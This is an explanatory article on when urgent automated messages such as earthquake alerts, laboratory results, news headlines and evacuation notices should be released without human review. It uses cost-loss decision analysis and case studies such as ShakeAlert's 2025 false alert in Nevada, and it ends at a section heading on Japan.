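# When time-critical automated information should go out without human review

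## What does it mean to send information without human review?

Automatic release means sending a message or result without a person approving that particular item. Earthquake warnings to phones are sent this way, as are many routine blood results, some news reports and much of the data that trading programs read. The alternative is pre-release review, in which a person looks at the item and can stop it before it goes out. Most organisations that handle urgent information use both and have to decide which items to review. Review stops some errors, but it also takes time, and an earthquake warning has to arrive before the shaking to be useful.

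### One message from sensor to recipient

A message of this kind passes through six stages: source data, detection, wording, release, distribution, and the recipient's response. An earthquake alert on the US West Coast can go through all six in under half a minute. The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates the warning system there, ShakeAlert, and describes the sequence in its *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*. Sensors in the ground detect the fast, mostly harmless first waves and send their readings to a processing centre. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and size and how hard the ground will shake. If the estimates pass a threshold set by USGS, the system issues a data message in a fixed format, so wording and release are practically one step. Licensed partners, such as phone app providers, turn the message into alerts. The recipient may be a person who takes cover under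 a table or a machine that slows a train.

A county's evacuation notice goes through the same stages, but people carry out most of them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the US network that carries local officials' alerts to phones, radio and television, and its *Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) Process Map Playbook* (2023) describes the steps. An official learns of the fire and decides whether the public needs an alert. The alert originator, a separate role that FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* defines as an individual person at the keyboard, then writes the text, selects the area, goes through a checklist, obtains any required approvals, and sends the alert. The rest of the process is mostly automated. The network authenticates the sender and the message, which can confirm that an authorised office sent the notice but not that there is a fire, and passes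 the alert on within seconds.

Errors can enter at any stage, and a check covers only the stages before it. An editor who approves a text has not approved the translation that software makes of it afterwards. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, an editor's review of a published text no longer counts if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

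### Before, at release and after

People can act at three points in this chain. Before release, they write the rules that set which threshold triggers a message, what the template contains and who receives it. Under FEMA's process, local authorities prepare message templates, an alerting plan and operating procedures. They must also practise every month, and an authority that misses three monthly exercises in a row loses access to the network. At release, a person approves the item or holds it back. After release, people audit what went out, correct it, or stop the system. In FEMA's process, the originator confirms that the alert went through, and the authority watches how the public responds and decides whether to send an update or a cancellation.

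Sending information "without human review" means only that nobody approves each message before it goes out. ShakeAlert, an earthquake early warning system, is the clearest example. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out that scientists and emergency managers have time to approve most public warnings, but not individual earthquake alerts. People still chose ShakeAlert's thresholds and can examine its output later.

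In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems in software security, Ghanem (2026) attributes most disputes about "human oversight" to confusion over what the term means. One side means a person who approves each action, while the other means a person who sets limits in advance, watches, and can intervene. Ghanem calls these limits an action envelope. The machine can act at its own speed within the envelope, and people audit its actions afterwards. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

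The amount of checking can vary even when a person handles the release. USGS gives each entry in its public earthquake catalogue a status label, defined in its *ComCat Event Terms*. An "automatic" entry comes straight from the processing system, and no human has verified or altered it. A human has looked at a "reviewed" entry, but that review can range from a quick validity check to a careful reanalysis. Readers cannot tell from the label how thorough it was.

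EU law sets a stricter test of human review for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Since 2 August 2026, publishers must label such text as AI-generated unless a human has reviewed it and a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The rule still allows them to release unreviewed text with a label. The European Commission understands review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts. A spell-check, a cursory approval or an edit by a second AI system does not qualify. In the Commission's examples, an AI-generated storm warning on a weather institute's social media page needs the label if nobody has reviewed it, while a safety warning that a public official approves before distribution does not.

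### Two kinds of error, and what a check catches

A false alert is a message about something that did not happen or did not reach the stated level, as when a phone warns of strong shaking but the shaking is slight. An alert is missed when something happens and people receive no message, or receive it too late to use, as when an evacuation notice arrives after the fire has cut the road.

Reducing missed alerts increases false ones. Minson and colleagues simulated ten million earthquakes and an imaginary warning system that immediately has each one's size and location. They considered a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than a fifth of gravitational acceleration. If the system alerts this user only when the chance of such shaking is at least 50%, it misses 72% of the damaging earthquakes, and 31% of its alerts are false. If it alerts whenever the chance is at least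 10%, it misses only 27%, but 70% of its alerts are false. Human review could not remove these errors, because they come from the natural variability of shaking rather than from mistakes a reviewer could spot.

Other errors are mistakes, and the useful measure for those is the catch rate, the share of wrong items that a check stops. If a laboratory manager plants twenty wrong results in a reviewer's queue and the reviewer stops fifteen, the catch rate is 75%. Ghanem recommends measuring it this way at regular intervals. As a cruder indicator, Ghanem adds that a reviewer who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing.

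A single-source error is an error in the one feed that both the machine and its reviewer rely on. For example, when red cells burst in a blood sample tube, they leak potassium, the analyser reports a dangerously high value, and a reviewer who sees only the number has no reason to doubt it. *The communication of critical and unexpected pathology results* (Croal and Godber, 2026) therefore advises UK laboratories to rule out burst cells, old samples and contamination before acting on an extreme potassium result. That check works because it goes back to the sample. Similarly, one system triggers all of USGS's earthquake information channels, according to *PubTalk 1/2018* (USGS, 2018), so an editor who confirms a USGS notification on the USGS website has consulted the same source twice.

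Ghanem proposes measuring this problem by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on errors planted independently of the machine. A reviewer who misses 50% of the machine's errors and 25% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer's failures are independent of the machine's. A higher ratio means that the catch rate measured with planted errors overstates how well the reviewer catches the machine's own. Ghanem also expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's answer before forming their own, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

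### How long a check can take

The review window is the time between when information becomes available and when it stops being useful. If doctors need a potassium result within thirty minutes, the review window is at most thirty minutes, and the telephone call reporting the result must also fit within it.

People can be warned of earthquake shaking only seconds ahead. In *Expected Warning Times from the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, McGuire, Smith and colleagues (2021) calculated that, at one location, the first message would come out 11 to 12 seconds after the earthquake began and the strongest shaking would come at about 26 seconds. That leaves 14 or 15 seconds to deliver the warning and take cover. USGS's *What if the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Had Been Operating*, a reconstruction of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, assumes a delivery delay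 of 1 second for the Bay Area's rail operator, 4 seconds for phone apps and 8 seconds for government alerts broadcast by cell towers. With the 8-second delay, a person at the location in the 2021 study would have 6 or 7 seconds to take cover, and even a ten-second human review would use up all of that time.

Market news can lose its value just as fast. Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev (2024), in *Warp Speed Price Moves*, studied 50 heavily traded US stocks between 2008 and 2020, using a simple rule that bought or sold depending on whether a company's earnings beat or missed expectations. Trading immediately at the quoted prices earned 0.72% on average. A five-second delay cut that to 0.41%, and with longer delays the gain was no longer statistically significant. The market also sped up over the period, and from 2016 on the rule made no significant profit at quoted prices even with no delay.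 These results are at the short end of the range because traders prepare for scheduled earnings announcements and the shares are among the most liquid. At the long end, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, looked at headlines about 56 large US companies and found no measurable price move left to trade on an hour after publication. Both figures apply to traders, while somebody who reads the news to decide how to vote can wait until evening.

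Timing is harder to estimate for evacuations. FEMA's process maps list each human step but not how long it takes. The time available depends on the hazard. A wind-driven fire near a town may leave minutes, while a flood moving down a long river may leave many hours.

Laboratories work to explicit time limits. A rule in the Chinese province of Zhejiang allows no more than 5% of emergency potassium reports to take over 30 minutes, according to *Logistic analysis of delayed reporting of emergency blood potassium*. At the hospital in that study, 57% took longer in 2022. In Germany, the *Position paper of DGKL and DIVI on requirements for laboratory services*, from the country's societies for laboratory and intensive-care medicine, reports broad agreement on a maximum of 60 minutes for a group of emergency tests where the danger is serious but a few minutes rarely matter. Croal and Godber want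 critical results communicated within 2 hours, but allow 24 hours for some that come up outside a family doctor's working hours. These limits are professional judgements about how long a patient can safely wait, rather than calculations from a measured loss of value. The German and Chinese limits also include the time the analysis takes, so a reviewer has only the remaining time.

| Information | Approximate review window | Basis |
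|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | 14–15 seconds at one location, less 1–8 seconds for delivery | McGuire and colleagues; USGS |
| Market headline | About 5 seconds after an earnings release; less than an hour for headlines on large companies | Christensen and colleagues; Wang |
| Evacuation notice | Minutes to hours | Rough range, by speed of the hazard; no measured figure |
| Laboratory result | 30–60 minutes for emergency tests; 2 hours for critical results; 24 hours for some others | *Logistic analysis of delayed reporting of emergency blood potassium*; *Position paper of DGKL and DIVI on requirements for laboratory services*; Croal and Godber |

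### Stakes, urgency and reversibility

People often call a message "critical" and leave it there, which runs together three properties that can point in different directions.

Stakes are the harm that follows if the item is wrong or missing. An important item doesn't always deserve a careful check, because when most of the harm comes from the item not arriving, each minute of checking adds to the harm the check was supposed to prevent.

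Urgency is how quickly information loses its value. Ghanem expresses it as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for a review. If a proper check takes two minutes, a laboratory result with a two-hour window has a ratio of 60, and an earthquake alert with a 15-second window has a ratio of about 0.13. When the ratio is below 1, nobody can review and approve the individual item in time, so the choice is between automatic release and no message. High-stakes information is not necessarily urgent. Reports on tissue samples are among the most serious in laboratory work, since pathologists diagnose most cancers from these samples, yet Croal and Godber note that relatively few of the reports need urgent communication. There is usually time for a second pathologist to spend an afternoon reviewing the slide.

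Reversibility is whether the harm can be undone, and how quickly. Ghanem ranks it as the most important property, arguing that a reversible error is only a setback. That is convincing for the security actions the paper has in mind, such as blocking a network address for an hour. It applies less clearly to messages, because a correction retracts the words but doesn't undo what people did after reading them. How much harm remains depends largely on the recipient. A person who crouched under a desk for a false earthquake alert has lost a few seconds, and a train that slowed down can speed up again. But Minson and colleagues cite a cost of more than $250 million for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, before counting the effect on the reactor's working life, and they doubt that a nuclear plant should act on these alerts at all.

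## When does waiting for a check cost more than it saves?

One calculation can combine stakes, urgency and the chance of error. Meteorologists worked out the core of it about a century ago for the simpler decision of whether to pay for protection against bad weather that may never come. Their rule doesn't include the time a check takes, but a few lines of algebra can add it.

### The cost-loss rule

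Suppose a town can grit its roads for $1,000 a night, and ice on untreated roads costs it $8,000 in accidents and delays. On 100 nights with a 20% chance of ice, gritting every time costs $100,000. Doing nothing leaves ice on about 20 of those nights and costs $160,000, so the town should grit. On 100 nights with a 10% chance of ice, gritting still costs $100,000, but doing nothing costs only $80,000. The two options break even at a 12.5% chance, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids. The rule is therefore to act when

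probability of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

Thompson (1972), in *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting*, explains that protection pays when the probability of a loss multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of protection. Thompson and Glenn Brier had published a formal derivation in 1955, in a paper that Glahn (2004) counts among the field's landmarks. The Swedish scientist Anders Ångström had already compared the cost of protection with the "risked value" in two papers of 1919 and 1922. Few people knew of these papers until the 1990s, when Liljas and Murphy (1994) described them in *Anders Angstrom and his early papers on probability forecasting*.

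The town's prices are invented, but its ratio of 0.125 is a real estimate for winter road gritting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects this and several other estimates from earlier studies. The others are lower: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. There are few such studies, but all these users should act on a chance well below 50%, and most of the time the action will turn out to have been unnecessary.

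### Why most alerts can be false and still worth sending

Minson and colleagues worked out how much a user gains from acting on earthquake alerts that are mostly false. Records of strong shaking are too sparse for reliable statistics, so they used simulated earthquakes. One simulation covers more than 40 million California earthquakes of magnitude 4 to 8 over 480,000 years, as felt in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. The other is the set of ten million earthquakes described earlier, scattered at random across the state. For each earthquake, a standard formula gave the typical shaking at the user's location, and the simulated warning system based its alert on that figure. A random draw then gave the "actual" shaking, typically differing from the formula's figure by about a factor of two either way. Comparing the two showed whether the alert was correct, false or missed.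 The proportions of correct, false and missed alerts were similar for all four cities and for the random set.

If the system waits for a prediction of damaging shaking, missed alerts are the most common result, because small earthquakes far outnumber large ones. Only 0.051% of the randomly placed earthquakes had typical shaking above a fifth of gravitational acceleration, the damage level in the earlier example. Each of the others is very unlikely to reach that level, but there are so many that they account for 72% of damaging earthquakes, all of which the system misses. With a stricter threshold that requires at least a 90% chance of damage, only 6% of alerts are false, but the system misses 98% of damaging earthquakes.

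Minson and colleagues then put a cost on each outcome. A user with alerts pays for protective action after every correct alert and every false one, and pays for the damage after every missed one. A user without alerts pays for the damage every time. Let r be the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the action, m the number of missed alerts per correct alert, and f the number of false alerts per correct alert. The share of the original cost that the alerts save is then

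cost reduction = [1 − (f + 1) ÷ r] ÷ (m + 1)

The formula divides false alerts, but not missed alerts, by r, so false alerts matter little to someone whose protective action is cheap.

For a user with r = 100, damage costs a hundred times as much as protection. If alerts go out at a 50% chance of damage, there are about 2.6 missed alerts and 0.45 false ones for each correct one, and the user saves 28%. If they go out at a 5% chance, the user saves 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are false. Because r is the inverse of the cost-loss ratio, the cost-loss rule would have this user act at a 1% chance, so even the 5% threshold is higher than it needs to be.

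The same thresholds give a very different result when protection is expensive. Minson and colleagues imagine a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. With a warning, the printer can shut them down in an orderly way, losing $200 of work, so r = 5. Ten damaging earthquakes cost $10,000 without warnings. With perfect warnings they still cost $2,000, because the printer has to stop the presses ten times, so no warning system can save more than 80%. With the simulation's more realistic error rates, and presses that jam at a fifth of gravitational acceleration, the printer saves about 20% with alerts at a 50% chance, 24% at a 10% chance, and only around 4% at a 5% chance, the setting that worked so well for the first user.

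These figures assume that users always respond, that the response prevents all the damage, and that the alert arrives in time. Timing strengthens the case for low thresholds, because a large earthquake takes time to grow and nobody can predict strong shaking until it has. A companion study, *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018), found that users who act on predictions of weaker shaking get longer warnings on average, while those who wait for predictions of strong shaking are less likely to be warned in time.

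*Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (Marcou, Lux and colleagues, 2025) replayed recordings of the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023 through one of ShakeAlert's algorithms. The first estimate came 4.6 seconds after the earthquake began and put the magnitude at 5.6. Eight seconds later the estimate peaked at 6.7, still well below the true magnitude. In this earthquake and the magnitude 7.5 one that followed the same day, people in strongly shaken areas could still have had up to 20 seconds of warning, but only if alerts went out even when the predicted shaking was weak or light. Waiting for more data is a kind of check, and here it would have used up the time that made the warning useful.

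### Adding a reviewer and a delay

The cost-loss rule compares acting with not acting. A newsroom or a laboratory has another option, which is to have someone check the item first. The extension below is original rather than drawn from the forecasting literature, and its worked cases use invented numbers. It needs seven quantities, with all the values and costs in the same unit:

- p is the probability that the item is true.
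- L is the value of releasing it promptly if it is true.
- F is the harm from releasing it if it is false.
- d is the review's catch rate for false items.
- b is the share of true items that the review blocks by mistake.
- v is the share of a true item's value that remains after the delay.
- c is the cost of the review itself.

With automatic release, a true item brings L and a false one costs F, so the average result is

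release = pL − (1 − p)F

With pre-release review, a true item gets through with probability 1 − b, and by then it is worth only vL. A false item slips through with probability 1 − d and does its full harm. The reviewer's time costs c whatever happens. The average result is

review = p(1 − b)vL − (1 − p)(1 − d)F − c

Now subtract the first line from the second. For false items, what remains is (1 − p)dF, the harm that the review prevents. For true items, it is a loss of pL[1 − (1 − b)v], the value that disappears through delay and mistaken blocking. Review beats automatic release when the harm prevented is greater than everything the review costs:

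(1 − p)dF > pL[1 − (1 − b)v] + c

Suppose a news headline has p = 0.99, L = 100 and F = 5,000, so one headline in a hundred is false, and a false one does fifty times as much harm as a true one does good. Review reduces the headline's value by a tenth (v = 0.9), never blocks a true headline (b = 0), and costs 2. The right-hand side is 0.99 × 100 × 0.1 + 2 = 11.9. If the reviewer catches half of the false headlines, the left-hand side is 0.01 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 25, and review is worthwhile. If the reviewer catches a tenth, the left-hand side is 5, and publishing at once is better. The break-even catch rate is about 24%. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a review. A newsroom that has never measured its catch rate, for instance by planting errors as Ghanem recommends, can't tell whether its review is helping.

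The result is just as sensitive to delay. With a 50% catch rate, reviewing this headline is no longer worthwhile once the delay removes more than about 23% of the headline's value. In the earnings trades that Christensen and colleagues studied, a five-second delay removed about 43% of the profit. If the headline lost value that fast, the reviewer would have to catch 89% of false items to make review worthwhile. Mistaken blocking matters less here. Wrongly blocking 5% of true headlines raises the right-hand side from 11.9 to about 16.4, which is still below the 25 on the left.

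For an earthquake alert, v is 0 because the shaking arrives before the reviewer finishes. For the user with r = 100, if the damage counts as 100 and the action as 1, a correct alert is worth 99 and a false one loses 1. If 21% of the alerts are correct, as with the 5% threshold above, automatic release is worth 0.21 × 99 − 0.79 × 1 = 20 per alert. An unpaid reviewer who made no mistakes would save the 0.79 lost to false alerts but forfeit the 20.79 gained from correct ones.

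### When sending nothing is best

The inequality compares only review and automatic release, but both can be worse than sending nothing, which scores 0 on this scale. The better of the two is therefore worth choosing only if it scores above 0.

Suppose the headline rests on a shaky source and p is only 0.8. Automatic release now averages −920. Review with a 50% catch rate averages −430, which easily satisfies the inequality, but the newsroom would still do better not to run the story. Review is better than not running the story only if the catch rate is above 93%, so an editor may have checked the story and still be wrong to publish it.

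When v is 0, review is never better than sending nothing, because true items are worthless by the time it ends and some false ones may still get through. The choice is then between automatic release and sending nothing. Release is better when pL > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F ÷ (L + F). For the user with r = 100, that threshold is 1 ÷ 100, the same as in the cost-loss rule. For a plant where the damage is 100 but an emergency shutdown costs 80, a correct alert is worth only 20 and a false one costs 80. The plant should act only when the chance of damage is above 80%. Acting on alerts that are right 21% of the time would lose it an average of 59 per alert.

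| Case | Release at once | Review first | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, p = 0.99, reviewer catches 50% | 49 | 62.1 | Review |
| Headline, p = 0.99, reviewer catches 10% | 49 | 42.1 | Release |
| Headline, p = 0.8, reviewer catches 50% | −920 | −430 | Send nothing |
| Headline, p = 0.8, reviewer catches 95% | −920 | 20 | Review |
| Earthquake alert, cheap action | 20 | 0 at most | Release |
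| Earthquake alert, costly shutdown | −59 | 0 at most | Send nothing |

### Limits of the calculation

The calculation needs a value for p, and small errors in it can reverse the answer. For the first headline, with a 50% catch rate, review is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.48% of headlines are false. A newsroom that has published 300 headlines in a row without a mistake can't be sure it is below that level. If its true error rate were 1%, about twice the break-even level, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a run.

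Weather forecasters are better placed, because the next day's weather shows whether they were right. They can compare their stated probabilities with what happened and, as Richardson describes, relabel the ones that are consistently too high or too low. If rain follows only half of the forecasts that put its chance at 70%, the forecaster can relabel them as 50%. A machine's confidence score for a news item must be corrected in the same way before anyone uses it as p, which requires a record of which items turned out to be false.

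The calculation also treats L and F as if they fell on the same person, which they usually don't. The publisher of the first headline, for example, might gain the full 100 from being quick but bear only a tenth of the harm from a false story, while the person it defames bears the rest. The publisher's own F is then 500, so a review prevents only 2.5 of harm to the publisher instead of 25 overall, and the publisher skips a review that would be worth doing if everyone's losses counted. A liability rule that made the publisher pay the full 5,000 would correct that. Counting everyone's losses still leaves a question of fairness, because small benefits to thousands of readers can add up to more than the harm of ruining one person's reputation.

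Recipients also differ in what they need from the same message. Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When the forecast gave probabilities and each user picked a threshold to match their own ratio, every user gained more. Decades earlier, Nelson and Winter (1960) had similarly concluded in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions* that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable, without any gain in skill, by changing how they communicated them. Choosing a threshold works well for a railway or a factory, which can program its own. It is harder with a message to a million phones, where some people need only crouch and others might stop a machine.

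Rare disasters are a problem for any method based on averages. An F of 5,000 could mean that every false headline costs 5,000, or that 99 in every 100 cost nothing and the hundredth costs 500,000. The inequality gives the same answer in both cases, but a publisher with 100,000 in the bank would survive a loss of 5,000 and not one of 500,000. If one headline in a hundred is false, the ruinous kind would turn up about once in 10,000 headlines, and until then the publisher could conclude from its records that false headlines were harmless.

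Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, argues that an operator with limited capital should protect more often than the long-run rule requires, by acting on the cautious end of the plausible range for the probability. The extra cost can be modest. For five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, the long-run strategy cost 10.3% of the losses that protection could have prevented, and the cautious one cost 11.2%. Thompson thought limited capital important enough to use the cautious strategy when estimating the national benefits of better forecasts. The same caution means reviewing more in publishing, but sending more alerts in earthquake warning, where failing to send a needed alert is the ruinous error.

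Finally, the calculation treats each message separately, but people who have had several false alerts may ignore the next. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost-loss rule, starting with the fable. If answering a shout costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, the cost-loss ratio is $60 to $600, or 0.1. By that rule the boy should shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even if up to 90% of his shouts are false, but the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

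Roulston and Smith therefore assume that fewer people respond when the warning threshold is lower. In one version, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, about 40% of people would respond to warnings issued at a 1% chance and about 79% to warnings issued at a 30% chance. The best threshold is then about 30%, rather than the 1% given by the ordinary rule, and using it cuts the expected cost by roughly half. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.5, the best threshold moves much less and the savings are small. If the ratio is 0.01, the event is rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold can rise to around 60%. Raising it saves less than 5%, however, because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give. The UK's National Severe Weather Warning Service used a 60% threshold for its early warnings at the time, which Roulston and Smith suggest imperfect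 compliance might justify.

This shows only that lost trust could matter a great deal, because Roulston and Smith assumed the relationship between false alarms and response, which they say researchers understand poorly. Minson and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that false earthquake alerts might serve as drills. In the earthquake case above, the harm from a false alert is set at 1, for the disruption of crouching under a desk. Automatic release stays worthwhile until that harm, including the harm from any future warnings that people ignore as a result, passes about 26. Beyond that point, the remedy would be to raise the alert threshold, because the shaking would still arrive before a human could review the alert.

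## What happens when no person could check in time?

At 8:10 a.m. on 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake began near Willits in northern California. ShakeAlert released its first message 5.5 seconds later, without anyone approving it. More than a million people received an alert, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026).

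### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake's weak first wave travels at about 7 kilometres per second, and the strong wave behind it travels at about 4. The gap between them grows with distance, so people farther away get more warning.

At the processing centre, software looks for triggers, which are sudden jumps in a station's readings that can mark an earthquake's first wave. Traffic or a faulty instrument can also cause a trigger, so ShakeAlert looks for triggers at several stations, in an order that a single earthquake could have produced. It then calculates the location from the arrival times and a rough magnitude from the size of the first waves.

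ShakeAlert runs several methods at once (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*). One treats the earthquake as a single point, another estimates the line along which the fault is breaking, and a third measures how far the ground has shifted.

The first ShakeAlert message for the Willits earthquake put the magnitude at 5.7 and the location within half a kilometre of the true one, although no station was within 10 km (ShakeAlert, 2026). The magnitude estimate rose to 6.1 at 16.9 seconds and ended at 5.8 at 31.4 seconds, by which time the system was using 200 stations. In this case, waiting for more data would have made the message slightly worse.

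By the time the first message came out, the strong waves had spread 18 km. The places with the strongest shaking had the least warning. Willits, 12 km from the epicentre, had strong shaking and no warning. Ukiah, at 24 km, had about 2 seconds before moderate shaking, and Santa Rosa, at 112 km, had about 26 seconds before light shaking. These times don't include delivery to phones, which USGS assumed would take 4 to 8 seconds. With that delay, Ukiah would have had no warning and Santa Rosa would have had 18 to 22 seconds.

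Delivery can be faster than that. In an April 2025 earthquake, the MyShake app reached a fifth of the closest phones within half a second of receiving ShakeAlert's message, according to the *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. But in *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance using “Did You Feel It?”*, Saunders and Wald (2025) compared users' reports with the times when ShakeAlert published its messages, and found that many users reported late alerts, missed alerts or shorter warnings than those times implied.

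Each delivery channel also has its own threshold, and Cal OES sets out what each requires:

| Channel in California | Minimum estimated magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| MyShake app | 4.5 | Weak |
| Android phones | 4.5 | Weak |
| Government alerts via cell towers | 5.0 | Light |
| iPhones with earthquake alerts switched on | 5.0 | Light |

Magnitude 4.5 is below the level where damage is likely. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that ShakeAlert's operators chose this threshold deliberately, to allow for earthquakes that the system underestimates at first. As a result, many alerts go out for shaking that people hardly notice. After the Willits earthquake, people in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord wondered why their phones had gone off, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received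 alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) gives the "weak" threshold as the reason. Those alerts resulted from a decision about whom to disturb, not from a malfunction, and the best threshold depends on the tradeoffs discussed earlier.

### The earthquake that five stations reported

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. According to ShakeAlert (2025), the first message went out at 8:07:09 a.m. and predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds later. People as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles off, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on.

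Fang (2025) reported that day, in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, that USGS cancelled the alert several minutes later. By then anyone who was going to take cover had done so. At least one television station, KTVU, had reported the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, and the USGS website also listed it at first. Similarly, the Los Angeles Times had once published a machine-written story about a 1925 earthquake as if it were new.

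USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) attributes the false alert to bad data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three gave false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth was broken. The fifth, in a town, picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

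Requiring several stations to agree keeps the system from relying on any one station, as long as the stations fail separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each station gives a false trigger in one ten-second interval out of every 10,000. Three independent stations would all do so in the same interval about once in 300,000 years. But if the three share a communications link that fails in one interval out of ten million, and each failure makes all three trigger, they would give false triggers together about every three years. Near Carson City, the five triggers had only three separate causes: the communications fault, the broken instrument and the noise.

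With ten minutes, a reviewer might have noticed that the signals looked wrong, or that stations that should have detected a magnitude 5.9 earthquake were quiet, but in 7 seconds they would have seen five stations in agreement. The software could look for the same warning signs faster, or require more stations, but that takes longer where stations are sparse. When a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck 63 km east of Carson City a year earlier, the first message took 16.3 seconds (ShakeAlert, 2024). At the speed seen at Willits, the strong waves would by then have travelled nearly 60 km, almost the whole distance to the city, so any further wait would have used up the remaining warning time.

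### Questions from Congress

Five members of Congress wrote to USGS within a week (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking that never occurred, and what safeguards test odd readings before the public gets an alert. They also asked how USGS was working with local emergency managers and what criteria trigger an alert.

*After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that California's governor linked the false alert to federal funding cuts, and that the Interior Department, which oversees USGS, answered that the cause "was purely technical". It also reports a preliminary finding from the head of Nevada's seismological laboratory that a faulty power system at one station had played a part. Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist at Berkeley, said that this station had caused the data transmission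 problems and that the system should have thrown out the bad data. If so, a single failing power supply may have caused much of the episode, though it is unclear whether more money for maintenance would have prevented it.

Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which removed the immediate danger but also reduced coverage. In January, USGS promised to change how the software recognises and handles false triggers without slowing detection, but gave no completion date. Nevada officials, meanwhile, wanted more stations and by September 2026 were planning a statewide ShakeAlert network, according to 2 News Nevada's *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state*.

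### Alerts that never came, or came too weak

The false alert drew attention partly because it was unusual. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the system's first "through and through" false alert, although the system had sometimes alerted more people than it should have. The MyShake team said there had been more than 170 real alerts since 2019. One entirely false alert in six years is a very good record, but it doesn't show how often the system failed to send an alert for a real earthquake.

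The most detailed count covers October 2019 to the start of September 2023. In that time, ShakeAlert detected 95 events that it put at magnitude 4.5 or above, and Lux and colleagues found that 94 were real earthquakes. ShakeAlert's internal rules classed seven of the 95 as "false" because the official catalogue had no match within 100 km and 30 seconds. Six of those were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place. The seventh, years before the Carson City alert, had no earthquake behind it. An event detected by the software doesn't necessarily trigger a phone alert, which may be why de Groot could still call the 2025 alert the first.

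For the public, the record over those four years looks less impressive. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* counts 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes. The system mislocated seven of the missed earthquakes and underestimated the other five. Many were at the edge of the sensor network or offshore, beyond it. Cal OES attributes about 70% of false and missed alerts to the area around Cape Mendocino, where three tectonic plates meet, mostly under the sea.

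A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off that cape on 5 December 2024. Lux and colleagues found that the first estimate took 15 seconds and put the magnitude at only 5.6. Phones still received about five million alerts, and the longest warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds. This was partly luck, because a false early trigger at one station kept the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, close to the truth.

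Google's Android system performed much worse in Türkiye on 6 February 2023. It uses phones as sensors. When many phones lying still in one area begin to shake together, Google's servers infer an earthquake. Boone and Rodriguez (2026) point out in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* that this makes it valuable in countries with no warning network of their own, such as Venezuela, where two deadly earthquakes struck in June 2026. In Türkiye, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck at 4:17 in the morning, and the system put its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. Google told the BBC in 2025 that it had sent only 469 of its loudest alerts, which take over the screen, and about half a million of a quieter kind that a sleeping person could easily miss.

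Google's researchers later tested an improved version of the software on the same earthquake and published the result in *Science*. The new version would have sent 10 million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. This is strong evidence that the old software was at fault rather than the phones. It is weaker evidence about how the new version would handle the next large earthquake, because the researchers already knew which earthquake they had to get right. The ShakeAlert algorithm that Marcou and colleagues tested on the same earthquake does not use phones, and its first estimate was also far too low.

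### Japan's repairs

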